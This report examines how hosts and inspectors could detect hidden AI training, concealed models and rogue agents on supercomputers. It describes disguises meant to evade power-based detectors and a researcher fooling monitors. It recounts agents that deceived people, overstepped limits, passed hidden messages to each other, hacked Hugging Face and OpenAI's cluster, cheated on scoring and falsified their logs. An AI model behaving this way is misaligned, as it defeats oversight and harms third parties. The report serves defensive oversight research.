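A false-alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but it would be a serious problem at a busy centre. Summit's 1.6 million jobs in 2021 come to about 4,400 a day. If the detector made one decision per job, and almost none of the jobs were training, the number of false alarms would be

4,400 × 0.0306 ≈ 134 a day

Checking the detector's alarms would take 22 hours of staff time a day, at ten minutes per alarm. If one job in a thousand were hidden training, the detector would catch about four such jobs a day, and about 97% of its alarms would still be false.

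The real figure could be better or worse. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their rate from short windows, and combining all the windows from a long job should reduce the errors. But Summit's mixture of jobs was very different from theirs. A host can set the detector to raise an alarm only at high confidence, though the detector would then miss more training.

Combining the detector with another check, such as one for unfamiliar software, would probably work better. If unfamiliar software turned up in 5% of innocent jobs, independently of the detector's mistakes, only about seven innocent jobs a day would fail both checks. A small team could investigate that many, starting with those that used the most GPU time, since a ten-minute job is unlikely to have trained anything important.

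### A 70-billion-weight model on two GPUs

At two bytes per weight, a finished model with 70 billion weights takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

A 140-gigabyte language model fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving 20 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Two GPUs make up 0.02% of a 10,000-GPU cluster.

The operator wouldn't notice the hidden model from the cluster's total power consumption. If the nodes used as much power as those in Fire-Flyer II, at 2.5 kilowatts for eight GPUs, two GPUs and their share of the node would draw about 625 watts, while the whole cluster would draw about 3.1 megawatts. A 1% change in that total would be 31 kilowatts, or 50 times what the hidden model uses, and real machines can vary by far more than 1%. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found a large gap between average and peak power at NERSC, which they attributed to the different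 applications running there. Total power is more useful for finding large training runs, in which the power use of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulation that this can work.

Rahman and Tajdari's main result wouldn't help much either, because a finished model isn't training. The first stage of their software separates AI of any kind from other work, so it might detect a finished model in use, but the 98.2% figure is for detecting whether a GPU is training.

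Job records are more promising because they list every job separately, however small it is. If the model ran all month, the records would show one project using two GPUs day and night, or 1,440 GPU-hours over 30 days. Frontier limits its smallest jobs to two hours, so a user there would have to submit 12 jobs a day to keep a model running. (Jobs that an AI agent submitted under the user's login would look the same.)

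Twelve jobs a day isn't suspicious in itself. One of SIREN's volunteers submitted 11,782 jobs in less than three months, or more than 130 a day, using only standard system programs. The host would need to combine several weak clues. In the chemist's project, these might be a language-model package, a 140-gigabyte file and GPU memory that is at least 88% full, whereas VASP jobs rarely use more than a third. Each has an innocent explanation, but a catalyst simulation is unlikely to produce all of them.

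The host could therefore catch this model, but probably only if it had automated the comparison. At a centre that handles thousands of jobs a day, nobody is likely to open the record of a two-GPU job that finished normally and stayed within its allocation.

### Clusters that already train neural networks

On a cluster that runs only conventional economic models, almost any AI job would be unusual. Solving a DSGE model doesn't require a language-model package or a GPU loaded with model weights, so staff could set an alarm for common AI software and would rarely have to respond to it.

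The same alarm would be useless on a cluster where people train neural networks to forecast inflation or share prices. The approved jobs there load the same packages as an unauthorised AI job, keep the GPUs busy in a similar way and save the same kinds of checkpoint. Suppose the cluster handles 250 jobs a day, as the Kansas City Fed's Bear does. If none of them were AI, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would flag seven or eight by mistake. If 100 were approved neural-network training, it would flag about 104. Nearly all of those flags would correctly identify AI jobs, but staff would still not know whether any of the jobs was unauthorised.

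Size is probably the best remaining clue. The 140-gigabyte model is at least 70 times larger than the models Fire-Flyer II was designed for, which had under a billion weights. A host could require each AI project to declare the largest model it will use and the number of GPUs it needs, then investigate any job that far exceeds either. It could check this from memory readings and file sizes, without looking at a trading firm's data or a central bank's unpublished forecasts. Keeping AI projects on their own part of the machine, as the Swiss centre does on Alps, would also make the rest of the machine easier to monitor.

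Model size no longer helps an operator spot an unauthorised job once the approved models are large too. Suppose a fund already runs a 70-billion-weight model to summarise company news, and an employee replaces it with a stolen model of the same size and design. The job would use the same software, the same amount of memory and nearly the same power.

The host would then have to check the weights themselves, by keeping fingerprints of the approved models and confirming that each job loads one of them. That is manageable for a fund that changes its model twice a year, but much harder for a research team that trains new models every day, because somebody would have to approve each new checkpoint file.

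## Could an outside inspector detect hidden AI work without trusting the operator?

An inspector with their own sensor could probably detect a large hidden training run, because training gives a chip's power draw a regular pattern that is hard to disguise. So far the evidence comes from single chips and a computer simulation, not from a working cluster. A finished model that only answers questions would be much harder to detect.

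Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses telemetry that passes through the host's own software, so that telemetry isn't enough when the host is the suspect. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest host could supply false readings, and that no improvement to the detector would then help.

A sensor outside the chip can take readings without relying on the host's software. In two of the experiments described here, researchers used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a power cable and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. The host still decides what the chip runs, but it has to change the computation to change the reading, which usually slows the work.

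The host would also have to trust the inspector's sensors. Researchers have used measurements like those the sensors take to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks, so a trading firm or a weapons laboratory would have good reason to object. Both sides could agree on a simple, open sensor design, keep the sensors off the internet, and let the host take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.

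### The rhythm of training

In each iteration of a large training run, the GPUs calculate how the weights should change and then exchange their results so that they all apply the same update. They use more power while calculating than while communicating. Thousands of GPUs do this in step, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson and colleagues use a published model in which the calculation takes up 55 to 80% of each iteration and power drops by about 30% during communication.

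A single GPU doesn't have to wait for others, so the rhythm in its power draw is much fainter. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation of only a few watts out of about 370. But a fast sensor can also detect when the chip updates its weights. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic speed does, so power dips briefly.

Inference doesn't update the model's weights. A busy AI service also constantly adds and removes users' requests, so its power draw varies without a regular rhythm.

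### Telling training from other work on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took about 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They made ten recordings of each model running inference and ten of each of three kinds of training, for a total of 680. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, from sorting numbers to leaving the chip idle.

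The detector reduced each recording to 30 measurements, mostly of how much the current varied at different frequencies. One set of decision trees then classified the work as AI or not, and a second set classified AI work as training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, the detector was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". It was still right about 95% of the time with 1/256 as many readings, so an inspector could probably use a much slower and cheaper sensor.

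The 97% result doesn't cover text generation, which is what most people use language models for, because the models in the inference recordings only read prompts. The experiment also used only one chip, so it doesn't show whether the detector would work on another type.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference in four different ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but they designed that test with this disguise in mind, and a new disguise might evade it more often.

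The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a run that would normally take 29 days would take about 40 to 95. An operator racing competitors might find that delay too long, but one that only wanted to avoid a legal limit might accept it.

### Flagging anything the host didn't declare

A detector that learns from examples of AI training may miss training that looks different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne instead taught a detector only what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else.

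Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The detector scored each five-second window on how unusual it was compared with recordings of that work. It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows scored too high.

On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among the declared inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. The median detection delay was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work with nothing hidden.

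In earlier recordings, the detector had flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for five kinds of disguise, though it hadn't been trained on any of them. But nobody had designed these disguises to beat this detector, and they didn't include the one that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to catch.

The method depends heavily on the recordings of honest work, called the reference. An incomplete or corrupted reference can make the detector miss hidden work. In the worst test, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a template must first establish that the template is genuine.

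Inspectors could reduce this risk by watching the host make the recordings, spreading them over several days, and regularly running a known training job to check that the detector flags it. The recordings need to cover several days because even honest work varies. With a short reference from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. The known training job would have exposed the blinded detector, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But that job has to resemble what a dishonest host might run, because a detector that catches obvious training can still miss disguised training.

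Kimpson also tested two detectors built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings on recordings made by someone else. One mistook all the honest prompt reading for training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector who brought a ready-made detector to a new site wouldn't know which error to expect.

### One meter for the whole building

Putting a coil on every chip in a large cluster would take a lot of work, so Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one meter on the building's power supply might be enough. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they used a simulation. In each simulated five-minute window, one large job used 90% of the AI computers' peak power, and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

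Looking for a perfectly steady rhythm doesn't work well, because real training speeds up and slows down as chips get hot or network links become congested. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces and measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms in each, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Then it finds the path through the pieces with the highest score:

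score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ 36

A rhythm's strength here is the logarithm of its power relative to what is typical for that piece, and moving to the next rhythm up or down counts as a jump of one. A path can therefore follow a slowly drifting rhythm, but it loses points for leaping between unrelated bits of noise.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 1% of the windows in which the large job was inference. At that setting, it caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm was fairly steady, and 96% when the rhythm drifted most. The detection rate of a simpler search for a fixed rhythm fell from 98% to 23% once there was moderate drift. An ordinary meter would be enough, as long as it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

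The researchers also tested eight disguises at various strengths, in 46 combinations. The detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows in 43 of the combinations. The most effective disguise, a later variant, hid 73% of the windows. By combining a day's 288 windows, the inspector still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. Most of the remaining runs would probably have stayed hidden however long the inspector watched.

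That disguise made a model learn less from the same amount of computation, though it didn't slow the chips. In a trial with a language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another disguise required 267% more, and the inspector always caught it within six hours. The model had only 30 million weights, so these increases could be quite different for a frontier model.

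The simulation's training rhythm is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent a model of inference and have not compared it with real recordings. They also warn that the detector responds to a rhythm whatever its cause. Bulk inference and a chip's own power management can produce similar rhythms. Many scientific simulations also alternate between calculation and communication, but the honest windows included no such simulations, so the false-alarm rate on a scientific supercomputer could be well above 1%.

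### How much extra work could a power meter miss?

An inspector could also add up the electricity a machine used and check whether the declared work accounts for it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* However, the most energy-intensive calculations they measured used 25 times as much energy per operation as the least intensive, so the same meter reading is consistent with very different amounts of work.

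Researchers demonstrated that an operator could hide extra calculations equal to 41% of a chip's capacity without using enough energy to raise suspicion. That is as much arithmetic as an ordinary large training run gets out of a chip. Their worst-case upper limit for hidden work was 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip's capacity depends on the type of arithmetic. If the inspector assumes the hidden work is ordinary frontier training, the upper limit falls to 66%. The demonstration used artificial calculations, and useful AI work is probably harder to hide.

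The limit fell to 5.9% when the researchers applied every extra check and assumption they considered. To reach that limit, the inspector would have to repeat the declared work on trusted chips, know the clock speed of the host's chips, and assume that the hidden work resembled AI workloads the researchers had measured. No method of checking the clock speed without trusting the host is ready yet.

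Kimpson and colleagues didn't calculate a limit for a whole cluster. If the 5.9% limit applied to 10,000 A100s, the hidden capacity would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 21 months. That would rule out most secret frontier training. But 5.9% of the cluster is 590 GPUs, and a finished model with 70 billion weights fits on two, so the operator could still run one in secret.

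### False alarms on 10,000 GPUs

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds excellent for a single GPU. With a sensor on each of 10,000 GPUs, the same rate would give

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 190 people would have to be working on them at any moment.

This estimate rests on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be very different. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with about 30 to 6,300 an hour across the cluster (a 95% interval). The chip was also idle for 8.35 of those hours, which isn't typical of an expensive AI cluster. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, but such a short test can't rule out 6.3 an hour on each GPU, or 63,000 an hour across the cluster.

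A test on a real cluster could provide much better evidence. If 10,000 monitored GPUs ran legitimate work for three hours without an alarm, the rate of false alarms would probably be below one an hour for the whole cluster. The inspectors would need to be sure that nobody was training a model during the test.

Combining sensors could also help a lot, because a large training run affects many chips at once. Suppose the inspector investigates only when at least three of the eight GPUs in a node raise an alarm within the same minute. At Kimpson's rate, the chance of a false alarm on one GPU in any given minute is about 0.0019. For 1,250 nodes, the expected number of false alarms is then roughly

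1,250 × 60 × 56 × 0.0019³ ≈ 0.03 an hour

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three GPUs from eight. That is less than one a day. However, the calculation assumes that the GPUs raise false alarms independently, and they often wouldn't. If a scientist started an unusual but permitted program on all eight, they might all raise the alarm together. The rule would also miss a hidden model running on one or two GPUs.

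Monitoring the building's meter would produce far fewer false alarms than monitoring individual chips: about three a day, at a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window. An inspector could start with that meter and examine individual chips only after it raised an alarm. If the simulation is right, this would work well for large training runs, but a small hidden job would never set off the alarm.

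### Training is only part of the problem

All three experiments focus on training, but an unauthorised deployment may run only a model that has already been trained. The table gives a judgement of how well each method would detect hidden work that nobody has tried to disguise.

| Hidden work | Gargiulo and Kulp's detector | Kimpson's detector | The building's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Yes, in tests on one chip | Yes, in tests on one chip | Yes, in simulation |
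| A finished model on a machine that should run no AI | Probably, at least while it reads prompts | Probably, if the reference covers all the honest work | Unlikely |
| An unapproved model on a machine that should run a similar one | No | Probably not | No |

Kimpson's approach is the most promising for finished models because the inspector doesn't need to know what the hidden work is. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. The detector would probably miss a stolen model that had replaced a similar approved one, though Kimpson didn't test this.

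The approach would suit a company that runs a few models all day better than a shared supercomputer, because inspectors would have to record every kind of legitimate work, and scientists write new programs all the time. A central bank that used the same forecasting models every month would be easier to monitor. However, all the experiments used GPUs, and the older central bank clusters consist mostly of conventional processors, so someone would have to repeat the tests on those.

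### RAND's six layers of verification

Sensors are only one way to check on a host. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six. It calls them layers because each could provide separate evidence, and a host that got past one might still fail another. The paper considers governments checking one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which is a far larger scale than a model on two GPUs. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about the two-GPU case.

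| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Could it reveal a small hidden model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of what it ran | A flaw in the chip could undermine everything | Yes, if the chip is secure |
| Network taps | Separate devices log the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Perhaps, if its data passes through a tap |
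| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | The measurements are imprecise | Only if it looks unlike the declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in private | Everyone involved may be loyal to the host | Only if somebody knows and reports it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie well | Only if somebody knows and lets it slip |
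| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence | Unlikely |

**Security features in the chip** could give the clearest answer, because they record the computation itself. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware fault after selling the chip, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards the version in Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant so far, because it is on the AI chip itself. For now, it is better suited to checking work on a single GPU than to checking a whole frontier training run.

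**Network taps** would help detect hidden inference, since a model that serves outside users has to receive questions and send answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector's device fingerprint and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. If the inspector asked, the host would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. The method is still a proposal, and it covers only known data centres. Taps between individual chips could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment that connects the chips. The inspector could not use encrypted data without the key.

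Physical sensors work best if the inspector can also confirm that the declared work happened. Trusted computers could repeat randomly chosen parts of that work and compare the results. Inference is hard to repeat exactly because rounding and deliberate randomness can change the answer, but Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove each cause with fairly simple methods. The inspector would then check whether the declared work accounted for all of the machine's activity.

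**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology, and big AI projects involve many people who could report hidden work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. The host could send many employees to regular private meetings with the inspectors, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. These programmes are less useful if one administrator is running a stolen model on two GPUs, and they will become less useful for large projects as AI does more of the work and fewer people need to know about it.

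Interviews also depend on people, though an employee may reveal something by accident. Intelligence agencies don't need the host's cooperation, but they are more likely to look for a secret national AI project than for an unapproved model at a university.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections as a supplement to the six layers, because inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and someone could split a hidden project among many small sites. For a known supercomputer, though, inspections would be essential. If they had legal access, inspectors could check that the meter covers all the building's electricity and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. They could also ask whether the host's account of its work is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations. Inspectors could similarly question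 a hedge fund that claimed to need 10,000 GPUs for a simple price forecast.

For machines that mix AI with other work, they also suggest that the host could move the other work to conventional processors, so that inspectors would have less to explain on the GPUs. If the other work isn't secret, inspectors could look at it directly.

Experts disagree less than one might expect about whether such checks are possible, partly because there are so few of them. Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND paper, also worked on both studies by Kimpson and colleagues, while Gabriel Kulp worked on the RAND paper and the experiment with Gargiulo. The same company, Amodo Design, provided the H200s for both single-chip experiments. Replication by an unconnected group on different hardware would be valuable. A separate group reached a similar conclusion about the overall prospects in the Oxford Martin School's *Verification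 for International AI Governance*, which concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions.

### What should inspectors do after an alarm?

An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. The detector went off almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

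Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask the host for an explanation, since it may have made an honest mistake. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors could take more samples from the suspicious chips and interview the people who use them. They could then ask to see the code, which would reveal more of the host's secrets. In an extreme case, they could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. On a shared supercomputer, that would also stop the work of every honest tenant who needed those chips, so inspectors would need strong evidence before demanding it.

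## What if an AI agent starts the unauthorised work itself?

A supercomputer normally can't distinguish an AI agent from the person whose login it uses. If the chemist with the catalyst project starts an agent to prepare input files and submit jobs, the agent can open any file the chemist can. A job that the agent starts without being asked passes every identity check, because the chemist did log in.

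*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains why other common defences add little. A chemist who belongs to three projects gives the agent access to all three, even if its task concerns only one. Many agents also send questions to a language model on another company's computers, over an encrypted connection that the host has approved. The host can't read that traffic, so it wouldn't see if a question contained confidential data. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may find nothing odd, since the agent uses the chemist's normal programs.

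### Misled agents and agents that overreach

Sometimes an outsider causes the unauthorised work. Language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can hide a command in a data file or in the output of a software tool. If the agent follows that command, it does the attacker's work under the chemist's name. Shared supercomputers are especially exposed because scientists routinely trust files that others have put on the shared storage.

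An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal case in which each of an agent's steps looked acceptable, but together they led to a result nobody would have approved. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

The remedy depends on whether the agent was attacked or overreached by itself. After an attack, the host can remove the hidden command and look for whoever planted it. If the agent overreached by itself, there is no command to remove, and it may do the same on its next difficult task. Federal guidance on agent incidents covers only actions that nobody instructed. Li and colleagues concentrate on misled agents and assume that ordinary login checks would block a malicious one. Those checks would block an agent without an account, but an agent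 that a real user started already has one.

### What METR found at four AI companies

The best evidence on whether agents would start unauthorised work comes from AI companies, where agents already do much of the engineering. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored agents.

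METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

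METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do.

The evidence of motive came from incidents at the companies and from cheating in METR's own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start an unapproved job because it was stuck on a task, without any larger plan.

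To test whether a misbehaving model would have the opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read that reasoning, so it would be very hard for these models to fool them.

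This is less reassuring for a supercomputer centre, because its scheduler records an agent's jobs but the agent's reasoning usually stays with the user or the model's supplier. The centre would have to ask for it, preferably in the contract.

METR's process also had limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. But no company could veto the report, which improved on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

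METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026. No second round appears to have been published by early December. Since the first round, METR has published narrower reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review covers how far AI speeds up AI research. In it, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

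The finding about rogue deployments is therefore about nine months old, and the companies have released much stronger models since.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then to reach the internet.

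Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

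Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent on a supercomputer could face similar pressure if its allocation ran out before its simulation finished.

The table shows who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
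|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert apparently didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the shared service failed | Signs that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaw and told the software's maker on 6 July; tests resumed on 7 July |
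| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An unknown intruder | Hugging Face ended the attack and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI's agents were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face took two days to stop the attack after noticing it, with help from an open-weight Chinese model. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in three days later, nine days after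 they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had almost eight weeks of warning between the first sighting in late May and the alert that stopped the tests. On 27 June, staff investigated the right agents on the right network but let them continue. Odd behaviour is easy to excuse during a hacking test, and staff at a supercomputer centre could just as easily excuse a strange job from a project that has permission to use agents.

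METR's spring conclusion holds up fairly well, because the agents didn't last long once OpenAI made a serious effort to stop them. But it depends on a company recognising that it has something serious to investigate. The repairs of 5 and 6 July also worked only briefly. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had rebuilt the message board and were back on the internet.

OpenAI's staff had launched the agents and knew they were running, so this did not begin as a rogue deployment. Authorised agents did unauthorised work, and a supercomputer centre would probably see that kind of incident first too.

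OpenAI has software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because the people who made it already knew what had happened. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

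A host could copy that rule with little disruption. Pausing one project's jobs for an hour interrupts far less work than shutting down the whole machine, and jobs that save checkpoints would lose little progress.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 194 hours to read afterwards at ten seconds each. METR therefore had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The records were also not entirely trustworthy, because in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified some of its recorded actions, though only on a small scale.

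METR accepted no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its experiments. OpenAI could remove private information from the report. METR also admits it worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

### The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster

The second incident is closer to the risk that a supercomputer's host faces. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator control of a research cluster. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained credentials for the company's cloud services and used them in a way that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

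Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the alarm, though OpenAI's alarm did go off.

OpenAI discovered this incident itself, on the same day. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They acted much faster than they had with Hugging Face, but the agents had forged administrator credentials for the shared service six days before the alert.

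Some of the agents that took over the cluster ran on a different unreleased model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. They used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A host that suspends a misbehaving agent should therefore also check the files the agent left behind, or the next agent may use them to continue the work.

OpenAI then had trouble finding every copy of the model behind the Hugging Face attack and of closely related models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version that was handling very little traffic. There is no suggestion that agents had started this version, but OpenAI took six more days to find it even though the company was searching its own machines for its own models.

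The public learned about this incident much more slowly. OpenAI described the takeover of the cluster in August, and in November the newsletter writer Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that "we finally know the extent of what happened on July 19." METR's investigators couldn't check this incident because their agreed scope ended on 13 July. OpenAI did have outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

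It isn't clear that either incident had to be reported to any regulator. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally.

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. In September, METR's president discussed industry-wide patterns in written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

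### AEGIS, a limit on what each agent may do

To address this risk, Li and colleagues designed AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that checks what an agent does as well as whose login it uses. Three of the four designers work at Texas Tech University and the fourth works at NVIDIA.

Before the agent starts, AEGIS assigns it a profile of permitted behaviour for its task. The profile can specify which files the agent may read or change, which programs it may run, which outside addresses it may contact, how much data it may move, and how much time and memory it may use. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS links the profile to the agent's job number in Slurm, the scheduler that Frontier also uses.

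A small program on each compute node then records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. It sends a signed summary every second to a central checker, which compares it with the profile. The checker also looks at activity across agents, so if one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, AEGIS can flag a possible hidden channel between them. OpenAI's agents communicated in roughly this way.

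AEGIS has four levels of response. It can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS by staging four kinds of attack on a single 256-core node, three times each. It detected all twelve, typically in half a second, which was about the best possible result because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. At most a few hundred bytes got out before detection, but the attacks were tiny. On a 10-gigabit connection, half a second is enough to send 625 megabytes. The half-second doesn't include the time needed for suspension, but a 140-gigabyte model would take nearly two minutes to send, so AEGIS could stop most of that theft if suspension followed quickly.

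AEGIS also raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with a total of 42 actions. That is a small sample. Even if the actions were typical and independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action would be consistent with it:

1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%

At a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that took a thousand actions a day would set off ten false alarms a day. Agents used by real scientists would probably also do things that the designers didn't think to include.

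AEGIS's designers chose the attacks, the harmless work and the competing defences, so the comparisons are not very informative. Three of the competing defences caught two of the four attacks, and the other caught none. When Li and colleagues turned off one of AEGIS's specialised checks, it missed only the attack that check was meant to catch. This confirms that the parts work as intended. A better test would have an independent team invent new attacks and run them on a busy cluster.

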